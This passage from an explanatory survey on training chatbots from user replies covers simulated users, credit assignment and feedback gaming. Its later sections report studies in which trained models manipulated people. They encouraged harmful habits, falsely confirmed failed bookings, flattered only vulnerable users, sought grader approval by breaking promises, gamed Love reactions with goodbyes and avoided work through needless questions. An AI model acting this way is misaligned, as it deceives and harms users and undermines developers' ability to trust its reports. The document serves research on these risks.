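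Liu and colleagues next tested whether a model learns more from what users say than from the fact that they are dissatisfied. They took 20,000 conversations with negative feedback from each collection. For each conversation, they had GPT-4o-mini write two better answers, one based only on the original request and the other based also on the unsatisfactory answer and the user's complaint. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to give the new answers to the original requests.

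They tested the trained models on MTBench, which has 80 short questions written for the benchmark, and on 500 WildBench questions, which come from real users and are longer and more complex. GPT-4 scored the answers on both. The tests use different scales, but higher is better on each.

| Conversations and model | MTBench, request only | MTBench, with complaint | WildBench, request only | WildBench, with complaint |
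|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped in three of the four cases on MTBench and hurt in all four on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on the answers users complained about may help only with easier tasks. Their other explanation is that WildBench users may already state clearly what they want, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows their requests less closely.

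The second explanation fits the way they trained the models. In the vegan pasta example, the improved answer is vegan, but the training example contains only the request for pasta, so the model learns to add something that nobody asked for. A reward model that scored the new answers to LMSYS requests showed a similar pattern. It preferred the answer written using the complaint in 19% of comparisons when it was given only the original request, and in 48% when it was also given the complaint.

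The 2024 study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues reported better results from training. They trained three models on about 8,400 answers that had received positive feedback. In 69% to 81.5% of comparisons, a human rater preferred the trained versions to models that had never been trained to chat. With GPT-4 as the judge, the largest trained model was preferred 78% of the time, but a version trained on randomly chosen conversations was preferred 75% of the time. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning to chat rather than from the positive feedback.

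In September 2026, the same researchers answered the doubts about feedback in a paper that tested revision instead of training. As the previous section described, models fixed more faults in their answers when they could see the user's feedback, but judge models often failed to recognise the better revision. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also measured how much detail the feedback needs. They inserted known errors into good answers, such as the name of the wrong programming library, and asked Qwen3-8B to repair them. It succeeded in 49% of cases without feedback, 60% when told only that the answer was wrong, 66% when the feedback identified the problem, and 81% when the feedback explained the solution. Telling the model only that it was wrong therefore produced about a third of the improvement that came from explaining the solution.

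They suggest that judges overlook these repairs because a model that can't find a fault by itself also has trouble detecting when it has been fixed. Gemini 3 Flash picked the repaired answer in 88% of cases where it could have fixed the fault unaided, and in 72% of those where it had needed feedback.

The two groups' results are mostly compatible. Don-Yehiya and colleagues changed an answer with the feedback in view, so their experiment can show that a reply helps to repair the answer it refers to. Liu and colleagues changed the model, then tested it on other people's questions without feedback. The vegan correction helps to repair the original answer but doesn't improve the model's answers to other people's questions.

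When an answer written without feedback wins a comparison, Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the content of feedback doesn't always help, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the judge. Judging errors could have lowered the WildBench scores, since its questions are harder and GPT-4 may have missed real improvements, but it is less clear that they could explain a fall from 51.7 to 31.8. The strongest evidence that the judges are unreliable comes from the inserted errors, where the right answer was known. For real conversations, the program checked only whether a revision addressed the user's feedback, which favours revisions written with that feedback in view, and its judgments agreed poorly with human annotation. Repeating the training experiment with questions that a program can mark would help settle the disagreement.

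### Which message earned the reply?

Suppose a chatbot is helping someone plan a trip. It asks whether the user needs step-free access, and the user says yes. It recommends a hotel, then lists fourteen trains. The user writes, "Forget it." The list may have been too long, the user may have noticed the price of the hotel, or a child may have started crying in the next room. A rule that always attributes the user's reaction to the latest message would penalize the train list in all three cases. The useful question about access would get almost no credit, because the user's "yes" is neither praise nor complaint.

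Both studies of stored conversations relied on this rule. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a user may be asking for a change to an earlier answer.

If interruptions and bad moods are equally likely after any message, they add noise that a service with millions of users can average out by collecting enough replies. Collecting more replies doesn't remove errors that follow a pattern. For example, complaints are more common late in a conversation, probably in part because users whose problem has been solved have already left. A program that compared messages from different points in a conversation would wrongly score the later ones lower.

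Silence causes a similar error. Suppose that 100 users receive a curt answer, and 60 leave annoyed without replying, 30 say thanks and 10 complain. If thanks are worth +1, complaints are worth −1 and the program ignores silence, the average reward over the 40 replies is 0.5. A careful answer that draws 70 thanks and 30 complaints averages 0.4. The curt answer scores higher because most of the people it annoyed never replied. Counting silence as −1 would correct this case, but would also penalise an answer so complete that the user had nothing to add.

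Whether real users leave a conversation depends on what the chatbot said. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, studied WildChat conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed the user's position. Users left slightly more often after a challenge, so a reward based only on replies would underestimate how many people disliked being challenged. Between 6% and 10% of those who replied changed the subject. Hao and colleagues reduce the reward after a change of subject, and in Kleine Buening and colleagues' examples, an unrelated reply produces almost no training signal. Both approaches limit the harm from unrelated replies, but neither reveals what the user thought of the previous answer.

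#### Dividing the credit between turns

The effects of a good question may appear only several messages later. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of spreading credit over a conversation. It uses eight environments with simulated users, where the agent's tasks include guessing what the user is thinking of, persuading the user and planning a trip. Written rules give a reward when a turn makes progress. One scheme, reward-to-go, credits each turn with the discounted sum of its own reward and all later ones, so a useful question gets some credit for the progress that follows it.

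Suppose the agent asks two useful questions and then guesses correctly, so only the third turn earns a reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the schemes assign the following credit.

| Scheme | First question | Second question | Correct guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Same credit for every turn | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward-to-go | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Rescaling to between 0.5 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

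Training collapsed with the original rewards because so many turns received no reward. The other three schemes gave similar results, with the 8B model averaging 0.565 across the environments when every turn got the same credit, 0.554 with reward-to-go and 0.534 with rescaling. How the whole conversation was scored mattered more. Giving extra weight to early progress raised the average to 0.565, from 0.508 with a plain sum of the rewards.

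The method that did not try to identify the useful turns therefore did best. Qian and colleagues explain that simple rules can mislead. Rescaling treats a perceptive question and an irrelevant one alike if neither earns an immediate reward, while reward-to-go assumes that the turns closest to success contributed most. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, gained a lot from turn rewards in emotional conversations. Their simulator reported the user's feelings after every message, which gave the program far more information.

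Bao and colleagues judge a turn by comparing it with turns from similar moments in other attempts at the same task. Before each action, the agent notes what the task requires, what information is missing and what it has already tried. The program groups turns with matching notes and gives each turn a value of $\gamma^{n}R$, where $R$ is the final reward and $n$ is the number of turns still to come. It then subtracts the group's average from each value.

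For example, three attempts may all reach a point where the agent lacks a booking date. In one, the agent asks for the date and succeeds four turns later. In the other two, it repeats a failed search and never succeeds. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the values are 0.81, 0 and 0, and the average is 0.27. Before rescaling, the question gets +0.54 and each repeated search gets −0.27. Ordinary GRPO would give every turn in an attempt the same credit.

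When the simulated customer's replies were missing about 40% of their sentences, the new method raised success on the booking tasks from 72.0% to 76.8% for a 2B model and from 74.8% to 81.5% for a 4B model. Like rewinding conversations, the method needs several attempts at the same task, so it can't be applied directly to a single conversation with a real user.

### How simulated users supply the responses

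A user simulator typically takes a description of a person and what they want, along with the conversation so far, and generates that person's next message. The program can rerun the simulator from any earlier point in the conversation, which supplies the missing alternatives.

*MIMESIS* (2026) trains a user simulator using human conversations, then keeps it fixed while the agent practises with it. The simulator earns reward for playing the user well, and the agent for doing its task. If both were rewarded for the agent's success, the simulator could learn to accept worse responses.

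Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained a simulator to pass as a particular person. Their method, Turing-RL, shows a judge model the person's earlier messages and two possible replies, one real and one simulated. The judge gives a score $s$ from 1, if the real reply seems much more likely to be the person's, to 7, if the simulated one does. The simulator's reward is

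$$r = \frac{\min\{s, 5\} - 1}{6}.$$

Scores of 5, 6 and 7 all give a reward of about 0.67. The researchers added this limit because early versions learned to seem more human to the judge than the people they were imitating.

The researchers then asked 360 people to pick out the real replies. In chatbot conversations, participants chose the simulated reply 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a simulator trained to match the content of the real reply. In Reddit discussions, they chose the first simulator's reply 50% of the time and the content-matching simulator's 52%. The test shows that single messages can pass as human, but not that the simulator would respond to a good and a bad answer as differently as the real person would. The researchers did not use the simulator to train an assistant.

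### How simulated reactions differ from real ones

The reward depends on how the user's reaction changes with the chatbot's message. If a simulated user complains 10 percentage points too often after every message, the error cancels when a program compares two messages. But if it complains equally often after two messages that would draw different rates of complaint from a real user, the program can't learn from the comparison which message real users would complain about more.

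Huang compared real users with simulators by having the simulators write the next user message in the same WildChat conversations. When real users replied, they pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. A simulator based on the GPT model Luna 6 pushed back after 27.1% of each. An influence reward that used these averages and counted only pushback would be zero with the simulator but not with real users.

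The simulator responded much more strongly to whether the assistant was right. The table shows how often users pushed back. Another language model judged whether the assistant's position was correct.

| Assistant's message | Real users | Luna 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge, judged correct | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenge, judged incorrect | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsement, judged correct | 7.2% | 16.2% |
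| Endorsement, judged incorrect | 12.2% | 58.1% |

In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, but Luna 6, playing the same user, explained why it was wrong. A chatbot trained with a simulated user like this would get more feedback about factual errors than most real users give, so its progress may overstate what it could learn from people.

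The problem varies between models. Simulators based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 were about as sensitive as real users to being challenged, but they pushed back far too often overall, after up to 50% of challenges. The exact figures are uncertain because language models produced all the labels and the study did not randomly assign users to challenges or endorsements.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people who also played customers from written instructions, using the same 165 customer-service tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, and most of the general-purpose simulators made the tasks easier for it. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% from a GPT-4o simulator, which was also polite three times as often. People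 accused the agent of being ridiculous, while simulators tended to try another approach.

Simulated ratings from GPT-5.1 were also too generous: they were higher than people's ratings for how human-like the agent was and for willingness to use it again. Automatic scoring of the final result was no substitute for human ratings either. Among conversations counted as failures under the benchmark's rules, the human participants considered 70.6% successful.

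In *TRACER* (2026), human judges often recognised simulated customers because their writing was too tidy and they gave too much information at once. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) found that simulated customers kept showing interest when real customers lost it, so they are poor evidence about silence. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulators with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing the simulator altered an agent's success rate by up to 9 points, and simulators were least reliable as substitutes for speakers of African American and Indian English.

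### Does a more realistic simulator train a better agent?

Making a simulator less helpful isn't enough by itself. In Bao and colleagues' main experiment, a program replaced each sentence of the simulated customer's reply with a marker for inaudible speech at a probability of 0, 0.2 or 0.4. The customer's knowledge and goals stayed the same. The table shows the 4B model's success rate after ordinary GRPO training with complete or incomplete replies.

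| Task and training | Tested with complete replies | Tested with 40% of sentences missing |
|---|---|---|
| Retail service, complete replies | 53.9% | 41.2% |
| Retail service, 40% missing | 47.1% | 39.2% |
| Bookings, complete replies | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| Bookings, 40% missing | 85.9% | 74.8% |

Practising with incomplete replies did not reliably prepare the agent for them. It clearly helped only with the method that compared similar turns, and mainly on the booking tasks. A prompt warning the agent about missing information made it ask five times as often after a gap, but barely changed its success. The missing sentences were also easier to notice than real omissions, because they were replaced by markers, and a person who forgets to mention a date doesn't leave one.

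The most direct test of a simulator is to train an assistant with it and then give the assistant to real people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, ran this test on several simulators, keeping everything else the same. Some were ordinary language models told to play a user, and one had been fine-tuned on what people wrote in WildChat. Giving the role-playing models more detailed personas improved the resulting assistants, but they still did worse than the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator. Using a larger model helped only the fine-tuned simulator. Assistants trained with role-playing models also did poorly with other simulators, which suggests that they had adapted to the particular simulator they were trained with.

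Real people can be easier partners than simulated users. In two guessing games, Qian and colleagues' trained models did better with human participants than with GPT-4o as the user. In one game, the 8B model scored 0.78 with people and 0.56 with GPT-4o. GPT-4o usually answered "yes", "no" or "maybe", whereas people treated the game as a joint effort and gave hints such as "The event kind of happens in the past, but not that far". Customers with a problem to solve may be less generous, so the result doesn't contradict the customer-service study.

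### Who the partners were

The table below lists the main experiments by who supplied the responses. Only the robot in the shopping mall learned from live reactions. The chatbots and language models that learned from real people used stored conversations, so they couldn't try different messages. Those that could try different messages practised with simulated users or other game players.

| Experiment | Partner in training | Partner in testing |
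|---|---|---|
| Jaques and colleagues, social influence | Game agents | Game agents |
| Sarkar and colleagues, *Among Us* | Game agents | Game agents |
| Zhang and colleagues, social deduction | Game agents | Game agents |
| Franzmeyer and colleagues, counting options | Game agents | Game agents |
| Auzina and colleagues, Twenty Questions | Game agent | Game agent and simulated users |
| Jaques and colleagues, implicit preferences | Logged people | Live people |
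| De Lima and Yang, interviews | Logged people | Live people, as raters only |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues, 2024 | Logged people | Live person, as rater only |
| Liu and colleagues, content of feedback | Logged people | None, benchmarks only |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues, WildChat | Logged people | None, benchmarks only |
| Jin and colleagues, rewritten answers | Logged people | Simulated user and live people, as raters only |
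| Kleine Buening and colleagues, one user's preferences | Simulated user | Simulated user |
| *RLVER*, users with moods | Simulated users | Simulated users |
| Zhu and colleagues, credit for turns | Simulated users | Simulated users |
| Wan and colleagues, CURIO | Simulated users | Simulated users |
| *OpenClaw-RL*, scores and hints | Simulated users | Simulated users |
| Bao and colleagues, incomplete replies | Simulated users | Simulated users |
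| Geishauser and colleagues, information gain | Simulated users | Simulated users and live people |
| Qian and colleagues, *UserRL* | Simulated users | Simulated users and live people |
| Suh and colleagues, choice of simulator | Simulated users | Simulated users and live people |
| Ellis and colleagues, coding assistant | None, finished programs only | Simulated users and live people |
| Song and colleagues, shopping-mall robot | Live people | Live people |

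## What agents learn when they can influence the response that pays them

Even if a chatbot interprets every reply correctly, basing its reward on those replies lets it earn more by changing what the user knows, wants or feels, as well as by serving the user better. For example, it can earn thanks for a drafted email by giving the correct meeting date or by making a wrong one harder to notice.

Feedback gaming means obtaining good responses in ways that don't serve the person responding. Two mild cases are the 2019 chatbots that asked a question every turn and the CURIO teacher that pushed students towards one type. Researchers disagree about how severe the gaming can become and which rewards prevent it.

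### Preferences that an agent can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the standard reinforcement learning model to people whose preferences change. Alongside the ordinary state $s_t$, they track the person's cognitive state $\theta_t$, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's action can affect both, so the probability of what comes next is

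$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and two of them may disagree about the same event. The designer therefore has to choose whose judgement counts. One natural choice is to let the person judge each step as it happens, which gives the total

$$U_{RT} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is what happens at step $t$ and $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps the agent plans for.

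In the paper's main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one earns −100 but turns him into a believer, and every later one earns +100. Showing him one at every step therefore earns $-100 + 100(H-1)$ over $H$ steps, which is −100 for one step, 0 for two and +100 for three. If leaving Bob alone earns nothing, an agent that plans at least three steps ahead earns more by converting him. The researchers prove a more general result for people who have two possible reward functions and can't return to the first after switching to the second. If the influenced person gives a higher average reward in the long run than the agent could get without influencing them, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy influences them.

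Shortening the horizon removes this incentive but can create others. A video service that plans only one step ahead will recommend clickbait, because people click on it now and lose trust in the service later. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

Users also reply after reading the message, so if it has changed a user's mind, the user judges it by their new views and the agent never receives the −100. The paper uses the term "final reward" for judging everything by the person's last cognitive state, and finds that final reward makes converting Bob worthwhile even with a horizon of one step. It considers ordinary RLHF similar, because raters judge an answer after reading it.

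Judging everything by the person's initial preferences doesn't solve the problem either. If Bob is already a believer when the agent learns his preferences, the agent will try to keep him a believer, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. An agent that serves his initial ambition would push him to become a poet and to remain one.

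The paper compares eight objectives and finds a flaw in each. They either tend to encourage undesirable influence or are so cautious that the agent can hardly act. The most cautious one accepts a policy $\pi$ only if every version of the person would like it at least as much as having the agent do nothing:

$$\mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi) \ge \mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta.$$

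Here $\mathrm{EU}_\theta$ is the expected total reward as judged by version $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. This objective allows influence that everyone would welcome, such as good teaching. In Bob's case, though, the two versions disagree so strongly that it allows only doing nothing.

### Training on simulated thumbs up and down

These results describe the best possible policy, which training might never find. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training would find it, using four settings and starting with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training.

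| Setting | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user wants to give in to a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking assistance | A booking fails, but the user can't see this | To report success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on an action | The user is unsure about trying something harmful | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
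| Political questions | The question reveals the user's opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Other language models played the users and rated the conversations. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the latest version of the model and kept those with especially good or bad ratings. They trained the model to make the answers in the well-rated conversations more likely and those in the badly rated ones less likely. A reward program based on users' thanks and complaints instead of ratings would create the same incentive.

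Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The original model had behaved well in nearly all cases, and the algorithm could discover new behaviour only through random variation in the model's answers. The same pattern appeared in Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. Conversations lasted only one or two turns, so the model didn't need a long plan to benefit from misleading people. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to show whether longer conversations make the problem worse.

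In the booking setting, a false confirmation earns approval even from a user who isn't gullible, because the user can't check it yet. An honest report of the error tends to draw a complaint. The same problem could affect any reward based on the next reply when an agent does part of its work out of sight.

Williams and colleagues also let a trained model write out its reasoning before answering. The model almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said. Training had not included any written reasoning, so rewarding the answers alone was enough to distort it. The researchers caution that such reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at an answer.

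### Why 2% of users can be enough

Every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour at first, but the researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only a small share did. The model could see a short description of each user, which suggested that they were either independent or gullible and heavily reliant on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and give appropriate advice to the rest. The result also held when the vulnerable users' descriptions didn't include gullibility.

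An example with invented scores shows why a small group of vulnerable users matters. Honest advice scores 0.8 with most users and 0.2 with vulnerable ones, while flattery scores 0.3 with most users and 0.9 with vulnerable ones.

| Strategy | Most users (98%) | Vulnerable users (2%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest advice for everyone | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.788 |
| Flattery for everyone | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.312 |
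| Flattery for vulnerable users only | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.802 |

An agent that flatters everyone earns much less reward than an honest one, but an agent that flatters only vulnerable users earns more. If a fraction $f$ of users is vulnerable, targeting them adds $0.7f$ to the average reward, so the gain shrinks with the size of the group but never becomes a loss.

The model does have to recognise whom to flatter. Flattering a vulnerable user gains 0.7 and flattering anyone else loses 0.5, so flattery pays when the probability $q$ that the user is vulnerable satisfies

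$$0.7q > 0.5(1-q),$$

which means that $q$ must exceed about 0.42. If 2% of users are vulnerable, the model needs a clue that is at least 35 times as common among them as among other users. The descriptions in the experiment supplied such clues, and a chatbot that remembers past conversations might find them too.

An operator who watched only average satisfaction would see it rise from 0.788 to 0.802 and might welcome the change. Standard tests may not reveal the problem either. The models trained by Williams and colleagues often scored about the same as the original model on public tests of sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxicity, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, there was no difference.

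### Safety data, filters and real users

The first of two ways Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm was to mix ordinary safety training into every round. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up most of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on the public tests. A developer could therefore wrongly conclude that the model had become safer.

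The second used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. It often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to suggest that the user might not want to travel after all, which the filter was less likely to catch.

The experiment used simulated users. Williams and colleagues argue that repeatedly releasing such models to the public would be costly and might be unethical. They admit that some simulated reactions are unrealistic for most people and claim only that a minority might react that way. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how training on exploitable feedback affects a model, but it doesn't show how common such feedback is.

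Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations between real users and Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that it might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe risk, that of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Training on these ratings could therefore favour riskier conversations. Sharma and colleagues couldn't observe how the same users would have rated a more careful answer, so they couldn't tell whether the risky behaviour caused the approval. They also found users who had sent personal messages drafted by the chatbot and later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me",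 but a rating collected straight after the draft would have missed that regret.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this change, combined with others, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

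OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update because of the users' positive response. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

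This case shows that user approval can mislead a developer both as a reward in training and as a test of the trained model. We can't tell from it how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

### Goodbyes and needless questions

Meta's measurements were clearer because its researchers varied the weight of one reward. Users of its chatbot give about one message in a thousand a heart, called a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions of the chatbot on real users, with at least a million prompts for each.

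| Weight of the Love reward | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often send a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, so the model learned to say goodbye. The version with the largest weight sometimes repeated its goodbyes, even when the user had typed gibberish. The model could get hearts by imitating the moment at which people tend to react, without deceiving or persuading anyone. The 28% gain amounts to only about 280 more hearts per million messages.

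In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the coding company Cursor turns live users' responses into rewards for its coding model and produces a new version as often as every five hours. In one live comparison, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and the share of the model's edits that users kept rose by 2.28%.

At one point, the model learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward never penalised it for code it hadn't written. It made fewer and fewer edits until the engineers noticed and changed the reward.

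Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with outside a simulation, because real users want to get their work done and will object. This is plausible when the user can see the failure, as when a coding model writes no code, but less convincing for the GPT-4o update, which its first users liked. In Cursor's own example, the engineers found the problem by monitoring how often the model edited code, while the reward still favoured asking questions.

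The company Reflection's model Beam also learned to ask needless questions, but without manipulating its simulated users. It practised helping them with tasks such as customer service, some of which required it to ask for missing information. According to the Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), this habit then spread to conversations where the questions were unnecessary. The developers added two penalties to the reward for helpfulness, one for unnecessary content and one for withholding an answer, for example by asking for clarification instead. They set the strength of each penalty by checking how often its judgements agreed with human labels. The penalties reduced the needless questions, although the report doesn't give figures.

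Reflection also tried to predict which habits would spread. If a behaviour appears in a fraction $\pi$ of answers (here $\pi$ is not a policy), its log-odds $L = \ln(\pi/(1-\pi))$ change at the approximate rate

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\, \pi(1-\pi).$$

The constant $\kappa\eta$ is the speed of learning. The advantage $g$ is how far the behaviour's reward exceeds that of the alternatives, in standard deviations. If $g$ is positive, the behaviour spreads. The factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ is about 0.01 when the behaviour appears in 1% of answers and 0.25 when it appears in half, so the behaviour's log-odds rise about 25 times faster when it appears in half. A bad behaviour that is rewarded can therefore stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly.

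The developers measured $g$ before reinforcement learning began and used the forecasts to adjust rewards that would have encouraged unwanted habits, such as excessive formatting. This works only for behaviour a grader can detect. It would miss a false booking confirmation if the grader, like the user, couldn't see that the booking had failed.

### Learning what the grader wants

An agent may also learn a more general strategy of working out who scores it and what they reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). It is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards good service, a model that aims to please its grader behaves just like one that aims to serve its users.

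The researchers therefore changed what a model believed about its grader. They used several versions of OpenAI's o3 from one training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and memos. One copy's documents described an automatic grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then did a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool but needed that tool to finish.

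A version from early in training broke the promise in 40% of trials after learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and in 24% after learning that it rewarded honesty. For a version from late in training, the figures were 87% and 9%. Reinforcement learning had made the model's honesty depend much more on what it had learned about the grader.

The researchers also ran 14 coding tests with harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. On average, later versions followed the grader's preference more often when it conflicted with that of users or developers. Their choices between users and developers changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences. The shift toward the grader was clear in only some of the tests.

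The grader in these documents was an automatic program, not a conversation partner, and nobody had trained the models on users' replies. Højmark and colleagues also caution that reward-seeking can depend on the setting, so a model that seeks reward in coding tasks may not do so in conversation. Their results still matter for response-based rewards because the user takes the grader's place. A model that had learned to seek approval would serve users well when they could judge its work, but might not when they couldn't.

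### Staying close to the pretrained model

One defence is to penalise an agent for moving away from the model it started as, as Jaques and colleagues did with their 2019 chatbots. The penalty helps against strange or repetitive text, but it is much weaker against flattery, because ordinary language models already flatter.

If an agent chooses between whole messages, the best policy under the 2019 formula is

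$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto p(a \mid s)\, \exp\big(r(s,a)/c\big),$$

where $p$ is the pretrained model and a smaller $c$ makes the penalty weaker relative to the reward. Training therefore multiplies the odds of flattery over honesty by $\exp(\Delta r/c)$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward. In the earlier example, $\Delta r$ is 0.7 for vulnerable users and −0.5 for everyone else. Suppose that the pretrained model flatters 10% of the time with both groups.

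| Value of $c$ | Flattery with vulnerable users | Flattery with other users |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 99% | Less than 0.1% |

With a strong penalty, the model hardly learns to target anyone, but it would also hardly learn a helpful habit worth the same 0.7. With a weak penalty, it targets vulnerable users almost perfectly.

Meta's experiment supports this reasoning. Han and colleagues also penalised their models for diverging from the original model, but the goodbyes still increased. "Bye" is a normal thing to say, so the penalty did little to discourage it.

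### Rewarding only changes in knowledge

CURIO's accuracy gain and log gain do not reward flattery unless the user's reaction to it is informative. The teaching experiment showed that these rewards also discourage a chatbot from pushing users towards a false type.

However, CURIO assumes that each user's type is fixed. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, a person's type is part of $\theta$, which the agent can change. Suppose a teacher persuades a student with no settled preference to prefer stories. If the reward then treats stories as the true type, and the user model's belief in stories rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the teacher receives an accuracy gain of 0.30, the same as it would have received for discovering a preference the student already had. This problem could not appear with CURIO's simulated students because their types never changed.

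Knowledge about users can also make other rewards more dangerous. In the 2% example, a chatbot must be at least 42% sure that someone is vulnerable before flattery increases its expected reward. If a developer combined CURIO with a reward for user satisfaction, the chatbot could learn to recognise vulnerable users from CURIO and to exploit them from the satisfaction reward.

### Learning from corrections

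The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues doesn't turn the user's reply into a score, so thanks have no value in themselves. Because each adjustment to the model depends only on the next reply, the model gains nothing by making the user easier to please later. This removes much of the direct incentive to seek praise.

The agent can still learn the wrong lesson from this method when the user doesn't know what happened. If the agent falsely confirms a booking, the user might reply "Great, thanks!", which contains no correction and may even make the false confirmation seem more appropriate in hindsight. Hostile or mistaken corrections are another problem, as the researchers warn.

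Even well-meant feedback can do harm. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) repeatedly trained a model in a similar way, with a simulated user who accepted and often praised its refusals of harmful requests. The model still became more willing to comply with such requests. On a safety test with requests it had not trained on, its compliance rate rose from 31% to as much as 55% when it trained on answers it had written before seeing any feedback.

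These experiments used a small set of harmful requests. In early trials, randomly generated harmless requests did not have this effect, but some specially selected ones did when the feedback was a single fixed word of praise. The results therefore don't show that ordinary conversations would make a model unsafe. The risk Abdel Sadek and colleagues identify is separate from feedback gaming, since the model had no score to raise by influencing the user. It remains even when the person giving feedback is sincere and approves of the right behaviour.
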